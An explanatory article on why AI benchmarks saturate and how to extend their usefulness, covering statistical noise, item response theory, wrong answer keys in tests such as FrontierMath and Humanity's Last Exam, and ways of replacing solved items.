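# How to extend the useful life of AI benchmarks

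## What does it mean for a benchmark to be used up?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Each task, together with its scoring rule, is called an *item*. An item might be a multiple-choice chemistry question with its answer key, or a software bug with tests that a correct repair must pass. A model's *score* is usually the share of items it gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between models, and safety teams use them to check whether a model has acquired a dangerous skill.

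A benchmark is used up when the best models get nearly every item right, so their scores no longer show which model is stronger. This now tends to happen within a year or two of release. Benchmark makers respond by correcting wrong answer keys, replacing solved items with harder ones, keeping items secret, writing new ones on a schedule, or looking for more information in the items that models already solve. Which response helps depends on why the scores converged, which is rarely clear from a leaderboard alone.

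### Saturation and stagnation

*Headroom* is the difference between the best current score and the highest score a perfect model could reach, which is often a little under 100% because some answer keys are wrong. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as *saturated* when it has almost no headroom and its top models are statistically indistinguishable. To check whether the models can be distinguished, the paper compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error expected from a test with a limited number of questions. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks examined showed high saturation on an index built from this comparison.

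The definition does not depend on human performance. Even if every model beats the human experts on a test, the test can still rank the models as long as their scores differ clearly.

Top models can also tie far below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call *stagnation*. If the five best models all score around 30%, the cause may be a shared weakness, a noisy scoring procedure or flawed items, and a new kind of model may break the tie. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, gives the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles that became useful again after a breakthrough in model design. Stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart from scores alone, because nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far instead, so a stagnant benchmark can get the same index value as a saturated one.

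### Why the top scores bunch

A benchmark may be used up because the models have mastered the task. If the items cover the ability well and the best models pass nearly all of them, there is little left to measure. Akhtar and colleagues rightly insist that this kind of saturation is good news.

A second possibility is that the models still differ but the test is too small or too noisy to show it. Two models may fail at different rates on rare, awkward cases, and a benchmark with a few hundred items may contain only a handful of those.

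Contamination or tuning may also inflate the scores. *Contamination* means that test items, their answers or close copies have reached a model, either through its training data or through a web search during the test. Tuning can inflate scores even without a leak. If a developer checks every new version against the same benchmark and keeps whatever raises the score, the model will come to suit that benchmark better than it suits the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

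Testing models on a fresh batch of items of the same kind and difficulty can help separate these cases. A model that has mastered the task does as well on the new batch as on the old, while one that had seen the answers does worse. If the old test was merely too short, combining the two batches may begin to reveal differences between the models. In practice, several causes can be present at once, as in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from public software projects. According to an OpenAI report cited by Akhtar and colleagues, many of its frequently failed tasks have tests that reject working solutions, and scores on it increasingly reflect how much of the relevant code was in a model's training data.

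Inflation is a problem of *validity*, the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended ability. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that validity depends on both the benchmark and the system being tested. The same score on a programming test may support the claim that one model can program but not that another can, if the second model's developers optimised it on similar problems. On this view, saturation is a reason to re-examine what a benchmark's scores mean before writing a harder test.

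Benchmark scores can fail in two ways. They can be too close to the maximum to separate the models, or they can overstate the models' ability. Either problem can occur alone, since a perfectly secret test can still saturate and a badly leaked one can still have plenty of headroom.

### How small a lead can 500 items show?

Suppose that on a benchmark of 500 items model A scores 95% and model B scores 96%. A has 475 items right and B has 480. Would B still lead on another 500 items of the same kind? If the items are a random draw from a large pool of possible ones, the *standard error* of a score p on n items (roughly, how far the score typically lies from the one the model would get on the whole pool) is

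SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

This gives 0.97 points for A and 0.88 for B. Because the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, √(0.97² + 0.88²), or about 1.3 points. By the usual convention, a difference counts as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here about 2.6 points. B leads by 1 point, so the result doesn't justify ranking B above A. The benchmark would need about 3,300 items for a one-point lead to exceed that threshold.

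Scores like these are common at the frontier. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, and the top five models scored between 96% and 98%. By the formula above, the difference between 96% and 98% has a standard error of about 1 point, so even the largest gap among these five models falls just short of the bar. The formula also treats the prompts as unrelated, but they come in families of four variants that provide partly overlapping evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a standard error that accounts for such clusters.

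This calculation throws something away, however. A and B answered the *same* 500 items. If the set happens to contain many hard items, both scores fall together and the difference between them hardly moves. In symbols,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive whenever the two models tend to find the same items hard. The item-by-item comparison subtracts this shared part. What remains depends almost entirely on the items that one model passes and the other fails. In the example A fails 25 items and B fails 20, and the error of the one-point difference depends on how many of those failures they share:

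| Items both models fail | Items only A fails | Items only B fails | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (what chance alone would give) | 24 | 19 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 1.0 point |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 0.45 points |

Real pairs of models tend to be closest to the middle row. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models pair by pair across many benchmarks and found that, as a rule of thumb, with one attempt per item, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of a single score, which for A is 0.97 points. The lead in the bottom row is less decisive than its size of more than two standard errors suggests, because it rests on only five items where the models disagree. If the two models were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same model one time in sixteen.

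Another source of noise is the model itself, which may answer the same item correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces this noise, which Wang found is typically the larger part of the error in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single attempts can distinguish them. Without any new items, pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also re-analysed two training runs on SWE-bench Verified that had started from the same model, again without adding items. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference, pairing put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive versions of each model raised it to 3.5.

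So some benchmarks look saturated because people misinterpret the results. Better interpretation helps only up to a point, though. Averaging cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from using one particular set of 500 items, and as both models approach a perfect score, they disagree on fewer and fewer items.

### What a solved item still contributes

*Item response theory* (IRT), a statistical method from human testing, makes this loss precise. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item together, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the common two-parameter version to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The chance that a model passes an item is

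P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. With a = 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and a model 4.6 units above passes it 99% of the time.

How much does one answer narrow the estimate of θ? The standard measure is the item's *information*:

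I = a²P(1 − P)

When the discrimination parameter a is 1, an item that a model passes half the time provides 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information about the model's ability. An item that it passes 99% of the time provides 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, roughly one twenty-fifth as much. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total. If a model passes each of 500 items 99% of the time, the total is about 5. Twenty items that it passes half the time would give the same precision and cost less to run.

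Because the formula squares discrimination (a), a highly discriminating item can stay useful after less discriminating ones have stopped being so. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark they fitted. The formula is also symmetrical, so an item that nearly every model fails is as uninformative as one that nearly every model passes. A middling score therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark still distinguishes well between models. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran six Qwen3 models of increasing size on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. For 62% of the items, they could not fit a rise in correctness from the weakest model to the strongest.

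A simulation in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) suggests that a better scoring method can't recover the lost ranking, at least from right and wrong answers. The simulation kept the items fixed and made the test-takers progressively more able, which raised the share with perfect scores from 0.2% to about a quarter. Among the top fifth, the number of distinct ability estimates dropped from 369 to 43, and the rank correlation dropped from 0.55 to 0.28. A rival scoring model did no better. Test-takers who get everything right have identical answer records, so no formula can rank them from those records alone.

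IRT in this form is limited because it uses only a 1 or a 0 for each item, not how the model got there. Two models may both repair the same bug, one directly and the other after forty failed attempts at running the tests, and both receive a 1. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) starts from this gap and treats the *transcript*, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and tool calls, as evidence that the score discards. The IRT formula by itself also can't distinguish ability from memory. If many models have seen an item's answer, the fitted difficulty of that item comes out low.

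### How fast it happens, and why safety decisions suffer

In December 2025, R&D World listed scores on SWE-bench Verified of between 76% and 81% for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to the table in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. In six months, the gap to a perfect score had shrunk from about 19 points to 4.5, or some 22 items. The same table lists GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 94.1% and marks it "saturated". The testing firm Artificial Analysis now classes GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest. One OpenAI model had a perfect score on that contest before the end of 2025.

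For a customer choosing between two good models, a tie at 95% is a small nuisance. It is a bigger problem for safety decisions, which often rest on an upper bound on a model's ability. A developer tests a new model for some dangerous skill, the model fails much of the test, and the developer concludes that the skill is still below the level that would call for stronger safeguards. Once a model passes nearly everything, the developer can't draw that conclusion from the test, because the score shows only that the model's ability is *at least* as high as the test can measure.

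*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used up benchmarks. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of METR's tasks, and so few failures made the estimate imprecise, at 12 hours with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. The model had also maxed out Anthropic's own tests for the ability to automate the work of a junior researcher, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who judged that the model could not do this. They may well have been right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company's poll of its own staff than a test the model has failed. Later that year, METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities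 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described the capabilities that bear on AI research as "getting harder to measure".

ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, may show both failures of a score at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score puts no upper bound on the model's skill. It isn't a secure lower bound either, because the vulnerabilities were already public and the model might have seen some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026. Newer vulnerabilities address the worry about leakage, but they restore an upper bound only if the model fails on some of them. On a companion test, ExploitGym, the model's success rate was 42.4%, so that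 test can still measure further gains.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models quickly passed the expert baselines on most public multiple-choice tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons and approached perfect scores, though what such scores imply about practical danger is uncertain. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to benchmarks of this kind. Many tasks had stopped being informative, but a set of hard ones still separated the models, and the recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think bear on real-world risk. An average over all the items would understate those gains because it includes tasks that the models had solved long before.

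## How much of the ceiling is caused by wrong answer keys?

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and the answer key is wrong on 6 of them. A perfect model answers all 100 correctly but scores 94%, because the grader rejects its answers to those 6. This maximum is the test's *noise ceiling*. A model that scores 92% therefore has 2 points of headroom, not 8.

Other faults can lower the ceiling in the same way as wrong keys. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* lists ambiguous questions, logical inconsistencies and formatting problems that make a grader reject a correct answer.

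A model can also score above the ceiling. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, p the share of sound items that the model gets right, and m the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Then

score = (1 − e)p + em

A perfect model has p = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If e is 6%, a model that scores 96% must have matched at least a third of the wrong keys, even if it got every sound item right. It may have matched them by luck, which is easy on a multiple-choice test, or by making the same mistakes as the question writers. It may also have seen the keys in training, so a score above the ceiling can be a sign of contamination. The evidence is weak, though, because e is usually an estimate. If auditors check 200 random items and find 12 wrong keys, the error rate is probably between 3% and 9%. At 3%, the ceiling would be 97%, and a score of 96% would be below it.

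Near the top of the scale, even a few wrong keys can hide real differences between models. Suppose one model fails 1 of the 94 sound items on the 100-item test and another fails 3. The second makes three times as many mistakes, but both also lose the 6 items with wrong keys, so they score 93% and 91%. Anyone who takes 100% as the maximum would count 7 failures against 9. If the weaker model had learned three of the wrong keys from a leak, it would score 94% and rank above the stronger one.

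A high error rate also makes a nearly solved test look hard. If 40% of the answer keys are wrong, the ceiling is 60%, so a model that scores 55% has reached over nine-tenths of the achievable score.

### Errors in the older tests

The 6% in the example is close to a real figure. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and university subjects, was for years the standard measure of a model's general knowledge. For MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues had experts re-annotate a sample of its questions and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Among the virology questions, the figure was over half. A model scoring 90% on MMLU therefore had about 3.5 points of headroom left, not 10. The re-annotation eventually covered 5,700 of about 14,000 questions, so any errors in the rest were left uncorrected.

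*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) introduced "platinum" versions of 15 older benchmarks, including sets of school arithmetic problems. To save labour, Vendrow and colleagues ran several strong models on each benchmark and inspected by hand only the items where at least one model disagreed with the key. They corrected or dropped the faulty ones. Models still failed some of the simple questions that remained, and wrong keys could not explain these failures. However, the review method would miss any item where every model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

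### FrontierMath: an error rate of 42%

Harder tests can have far more errors, partly because choosing items that models fail also selects items with wrong keys. Harder tests are also more difficult to check. FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader awards one point or none. The answers are typically very large integers or complicated expressions, so a model will almost never match a key by luck, but a small error in the key makes every correct answer fail.

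When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, according to its post *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The post pooled 127 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and found that 57% had been solved at least once. Epoch AI guessed that even unlimited runs would not raise that figure above 70%. Subtracting a cautious 10% for errors from the remaining 30% left about 20% of the problems "likely out of reach" for the models of the day.

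In a further test, GPT-5 made 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none. Extra attempts can't distinguish a hard problem from one with a wrong answer key, because a wrong key would cause even correct answers to be marked wrong.

More errors turned up in January 2026, when the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two Tier 4 problems. The grader for one had been rejecting correct answers from five model versions. The other had a faulty problem statement. So did one of the public sample problems, and several models had been correctly solving the misprinted version.

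On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 followed on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the counts below, which add up to 147 faulty problems out of 350, or 42%.

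| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Left in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| Share of version 1 without a known fault | 57% | 62% |

The last row shows the noise ceiling of version 1 if every fault made correct answers fail. For Tiers 1–3, it equals the share of problems that at least one model had solved by October 2025. The match is partly coincidence, since models may have been able to pass some faulty problems, for instance where the wording was ambiguous but the key matched one defensible reading. Still, it suggests that many problems that seemed too hard for models were actually faulty.

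Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on the day of the release that scores rose for every model while the rankings stayed similar. We would expect both results if every model fails the broken problems, because each model then loses points in proportion to its ability, which compresses the range of scores without changing their order.

GPT-5.4 Pro's scores show the size of the distortion. The model set the record on version 1 with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Its developer, OpenAI, had funded the test and could see much of it. Against ceilings of 57% and 62%, those scores would mean the model had already solved about 87% of the sound problems in Tiers 1–3 and about 61% of those in Tier 4. These are upper estimates, because any faulty problem it passed would lower them.

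When version 2 was released, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest scores, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The published record on Tiers 1–3 rose by 37 points, but on the estimate above, nearly all of that rise came from the corrections. On Tier 4, the record rose by 50 points, and perhaps half of that was a real improvement.

The corrections made the scores more valid, since a failure on version 2 is more likely to be the model's mistake. They also showed how few problems remain unsolved. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, and Fable 5 solved 36 of them (88%). A stronger model can therefore gain at most five problems, while the standard error of a score at that level is about 5 points. Before the audit, the test appeared to have years of use left, partly because errors in it had lowered the scores.

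### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 public questions written by experts in many fields and meant to be at the limit of human knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it. Scale AI describes two rounds of review, one to shortlist the best questions and another in which organisers and experts approved or rejected them. However, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

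FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agent on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and noticed that some answers looked wrong. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* describes how FutureHouse then had experts check the text-only questions in those subjects. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the test, and published a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, containing only questions that both people and its own AI tools had validated. According to a September 2025 update to the post, Scale AI then ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

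Part of the gap may come from what each side counted as an error. A published paper that contradicts an answer doesn't prove the answer wrong, because papers disagree with one another. At the frontier of a subject, researchers may disagree about the correct answer.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole test by a stricter standard in *HLE-Verified*. Subject experts judged each problem and answer, with models as a cross-check, and only 668 of the 2,500 items passed unchanged. The researchers revised and certified another 1,143. They could not resolve the remaining 689, which they published separately with a note on what expertise each would need.

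Estimates of the share of HLE items with something wrong are 18%, 29% and 73%. They differ in the subjects covered and in whether they count only items shown to be wrong or all items not shown to be correct. Revising the items raised scores by less than the highest estimate suggests. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose problem or answer had been wrong. Many of the revisions therefore can't have changed whether a model got the item right.

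The newest cleaned subset is HLE-Diamond, 1,000 questions selected by HLE's original makers and split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis adopted it in October 2026 in place of the full test. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%. The remaining headroom depends on how many wrong answer keys are left, and the announcement gives no error rate. Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning half but only 58% on the knowledge half. Wrong keys are probably more likely to remain in questions about obscure facts, because a reviewer can't derive the answer and has to find it in a source. They could explain some of the 20-point gap, though the models may just be weaker at recalling facts than at reasoning.

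### Who rechecks, and which items?

Rechecking only the items that a model failed biases its score upward. Evaluators may do this because these items are few and often have wrong keys. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 60 of them with wrong keys, and a model has seen some of the keys in training. It gets 893 of the 940 correctly keyed items right. On the other 60, it repeats the wrong key 30 times and gives the true answer 30 times. Its score under the original keys is 923 out of 1,000, or 92.3%.

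Suppose a model that has seen leaked answers scores 92.3% on a 1,000-item benchmark. Reviewers who check only its 77 failures find 30 wrong keys, and correcting them raises the score to 95.3%. Reviewers who check all 1,000 items find another 30 wrong keys that the model had matched, and correcting those too returns the score to 92.3%, the model's true accuracy. The partial audit's score is three points too high because it still credits the model for matching leaked wrong answers. Checking only one model's failures also favours that model over its rivals, because items that only the rivals failed may never be reviewed.

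A full recheck can take a great deal of specialist time. FrontierMath has 350 problems, and each takes a specialist hours or sometimes days. A quicker remedy is for reviewers to also check a random sample of the items that the model passed. In the example, they would find about three wrong keys in a sample of 100, enough to show that the corrected score is too high.

The reviewers may have a stake in the result. FutureHouse found fault with HLE while testing its own product, and Scale AI, which found the lower error rate, had helped build the test. This doesn't make either result wrong, but an independent reviewer would be more convincing. Epoch AI now offers something similar through Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit the quality of AI benchmarks and publish the results in one place, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*.

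Models now do much of the checking. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that examine a benchmark one task at a time, and ran them on 168 benchmarks. The agents look for gaps in the instructions, software that a task needs but doesn't mention, and graders that are too narrow. The researchers argue that human annotators can't reliably catch such faults. That is plausible for programming tests such as SWE-bench Verified, where a fault may appear only when someone runs the grader on a working solution that the test's author hadn't thought of.

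*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) used a much simpler method for multiple-choice tests. It replaced every option except the keyed answer with the name of an unrelated city, which should make the keyed answer obvious, and flagged the questions that models still got wrong. The flags showed some agreement with the expert labels from MMLU-Redux. But the method seems best suited to finding garbled or badly formed questions. If a key is wrong but sounds relevant, a model will probably still choose it over the city names, so the method will miss the error.

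A model's disagreement with an answer key is a good reason for a person to check the item. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence in their answers was strongly associated with errors in HLE, so confidence would help reviewers decide which items to check first. But a model's disagreement doesn't justify changing the key by itself. If reviewers adopt the answer that most models give, the test begins to measure agreement with those models, and a better model that finds the right answer is marked wrong.

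Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Of the 165 FrontierMath problems that models had solved by October 2025, 140 had been solved in at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch AI compared. Models that share abilities may well make the same mistakes too. The human review that followed the AI flags on FrontierMath is therefore essential to that audit, especially since a corrected test may rank some models that are closely related to those that helped correct it.

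Even with human review, an audit that begins with models is likely to be weakest on the problems that models can't solve, because they have no solution to compare with the key. The remaining errors should therefore be concentrated in the unsolved problems, which are the only ones that can still separate the best models. The five Tier 4 problems that Fable 5 failed may be the hardest in the set, or some of them may have errors that nobody has found yet.

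## How are solved items replaced with harder ones, and does the test still measure the same thing?

Claude Fable 5 left five problems unsolved in the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Before the end of the year, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which leaves about one unsolved. When models solve nearly all of a clean test, its makers need harder items to keep comparing models. They can delete the items that models solve, rework old items until models fail them, or write new ones. All three methods lower the scores, but lower scores alone don't prove that the test is useful again.

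### Deleting the solved items

The second version of CritPt, a physics benchmark, has 70 research-level problems. When it came out, seven frontier models tried every problem five times, and all seven solved 30 of the problems on every attempt. Artificial Analysis leaves those 30 out of its index and scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on those 40, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%.

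Suppose both models would also solve the 30 missing problems. Their scores on all 70 would then be

GPT-6 Astra: (30 + 0.72 × 40) / 70 = 84%

Claude Opus 5.5: (30 + 0.61 × 40) / 70 = 78%

and the lead would be 6 points. So the deletion nearly doubled the lead without adding any information. In both cases GPT-6 Astra is ahead by 4.4 problems (a fraction, because each score averages five attempts), and dividing by 40 instead of 70 makes that look like more. The standard error of the lead grows by almost the same factor, so anyone who doubted the 6-point lead has just as much reason to doubt the 11-point one. Only new problems could settle the matter.

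Deleting the 30 solved problems still makes sense because Artificial Analysis runs each problem five times, so every new model needs 150 fewer attempts. The rule is also strict enough that it will have removed few problems that the best models still sometimes fail. If each of the seven models solved a problem 95% of the time, all 35 attempts would succeed only about one time in six. The subset does lose some information about weaker models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 45% on it, may well fail some of the deleted problems, but those failures no longer count.

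In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure for deleting questions from older multiple-choice tests. They ran seven open models and dropped the easy questions, which all seven answered correctly with a confidence above 0.8. They kept a random tenth of these so that the test could still show whether a future model had lost the ability to answer them. They also dropped questions that all seven models could answer from the options alone, which they took as a sign of contamination, though options that give the answer away would have the same effect. They then searched for near-duplicates by comparing numerical representations of the texts, and deleted half of each cluster.

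This shrank MMLU from 14,042 questions to 8,000, and ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, from 3,530 to 1,097. The best model's score on MMLU fell from 84.1% to 74.3%, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that MMLU may therefore not be saturated yet. But that model got about 2,230 questions wrong on the full test and about 2,060 on the filtered one, so filtering left slightly fewer questions on which a better model could improve.

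The ranking of 29 models hardly changed on the three tests that Gupta and colleagues filtered. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, was between 0.95 and 0.98. They count this as a success, and it is one for anyone who wants the old ranking from a smaller test. But a filtered test that ranks the models as before can't also be much better at telling them apart. The scores' correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between answers, rose from 0.78 to 0.85 on ARC and by about 0.01 on MMLU, but fell slightly on CommonsenseQA.

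Benchmark makers can also delete whole tasks. BIG-Bench contains more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers across the field. To create its hard subset, BIG-Bench Hard, the makers first removed tasks with too few examples, no human scores or no simple scoring rule, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). They then kept only the 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that they randomly sampled up to 250 questions from each part of the subset, for a total of 6,511.

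A wrong answer key lowers the human score as well as the models' scores, so bad keys alone didn't qualify a task for BIG-Bench Hard. The makers chose whole tasks, so each task kept its easy questions along with the hard ones. The benchmark then served for several years as a standard test of general reasoning.

### Reworking old questions

Scores on MMLU had levelled off by 2024. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and more than a year later most leading models still scored between 86% and 87%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the test as *MMLU-Pro*. They ran eight small open models on the original questions and removed every question that more than four of them got right, 5,886 out of 13,937. They added harder questions from a website of science and engineering problems and from two existing sets of university-level questions. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote six more wrong options for each question,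 increasing the number of options from four to ten.

Experts checked the result in two rounds. In the first, they verified the answers and removed questions that were unsuitable for multiple choice. In the second, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged options that might be correct although the key counted them as wrong, and the experts ruled on each. They found 1,953 such options among the questions from MMLU alone. After they had removed all such options, 83% of the 12,032 questions still had ten options. Each added option makes a question harder to guess, but it may also turn out to be a second correct answer. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) adds still more wrong options to MMLU-Pro to make MMLU-Robust, which presumably runs the same risk.

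How much do the extra options contribute? If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/m

GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, which has four options per question. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 85% of the answers. With the same knowledge and ten options, it would have scored 86.4%, but it scored 72.6% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro. Less guessing therefore explains only about 2 points of the 16-point fall. The wrong options may also have been more tempting, but most of the difference probably comes from the questions. Adding options can't lower the score of a model that knows nearly every answer by much, because it rarely guesses.

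The new questions helped separate models. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about 2 points on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro. By the same arithmetic as for CritPt, deleting 42% of the questions would widen a 2-point lead to less than 4 points, so more than half of the new lead reflects something that the old test measured too weakly or not at all. Scores also depended less on how the instructions were worded. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 wordings, MMLU scores typically moved by 4 to 5 points and MMLU-Pro scores by about 2. Even so, MMLU-Pro remained useful for comparing frontier models for only about two years, and Artificial Analysis now lists it among its legacy evaluations.

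By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had largely stopped reporting it. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, attribute the high scores partly to progress in the models and partly to the benchmark's design. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, so a model could score well by guessing. Others had shortcuts. In one task, a model had to name the shape drawn by a list of commands, and the answer was "triangle" whenever the list contained three line commands. Most questions were also short and took only a few steps of reasoning.

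Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one from the same area. They used two Google models as references, one general-purpose and one specialised in reasoning, and reworked each task until both scored below 70%. Making the questions longer wasn't always enough. One old task asked for the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". The researchers first made the expressions much longer, but the reference model still got them right by writing a line of Python to evaluate the whole expression. They then replaced the plain "True" and "False" with short statements that the model has to judge for itself before combining them.

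At release, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These scores are low partly because they are harmonic means, which give the most weight to the weakest tasks. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. Measured by plain accuracy, the two best scores were 23.9% and 54.2%. A harmonic mean can suit a test of general reasoning because it stops a model from making up for complete failure on one task with high scores on others. But it can also increase a benchmark's apparent headroom without making any question harder.

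### New questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) invited experts to submit questions, tested each one on leading models of the day, and sent human reviewers only those that the models got wrong. Building a test from only the items that chosen current models fail is called *adversarial filtering*. It guarantees low scores at launch, whatever the questions are like. A question can pass the filter because it is deep, because it is obscure, or because its official answer is wrong, and only the reviewers can tell these cases apart.

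Open research problems avoid the last of these, because they have no official answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, selected them from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He chose only problems whose solution would merit publication in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access.

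The main difficulty with open problems is checking solutions. Some earlier benchmarks, such as HorizonMath, ask for an object that is hard to find but easy for a program to check, for instance an algorithm. Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which doesn't fit this format. The object may also not exist, in which case the item has no solution. Epoch AI estimates that this is true of 10–40% of the problems in another of its sets. If a conjecture in the Erdős benchmark is false, a model can still solve the item by proving the opposite. Human referees could check ordinary written proofs instead, but they would have to repeat the work for every new model. The First Proof project, which uses unpublished results as problems, needed 30 referees for 39 submissions.

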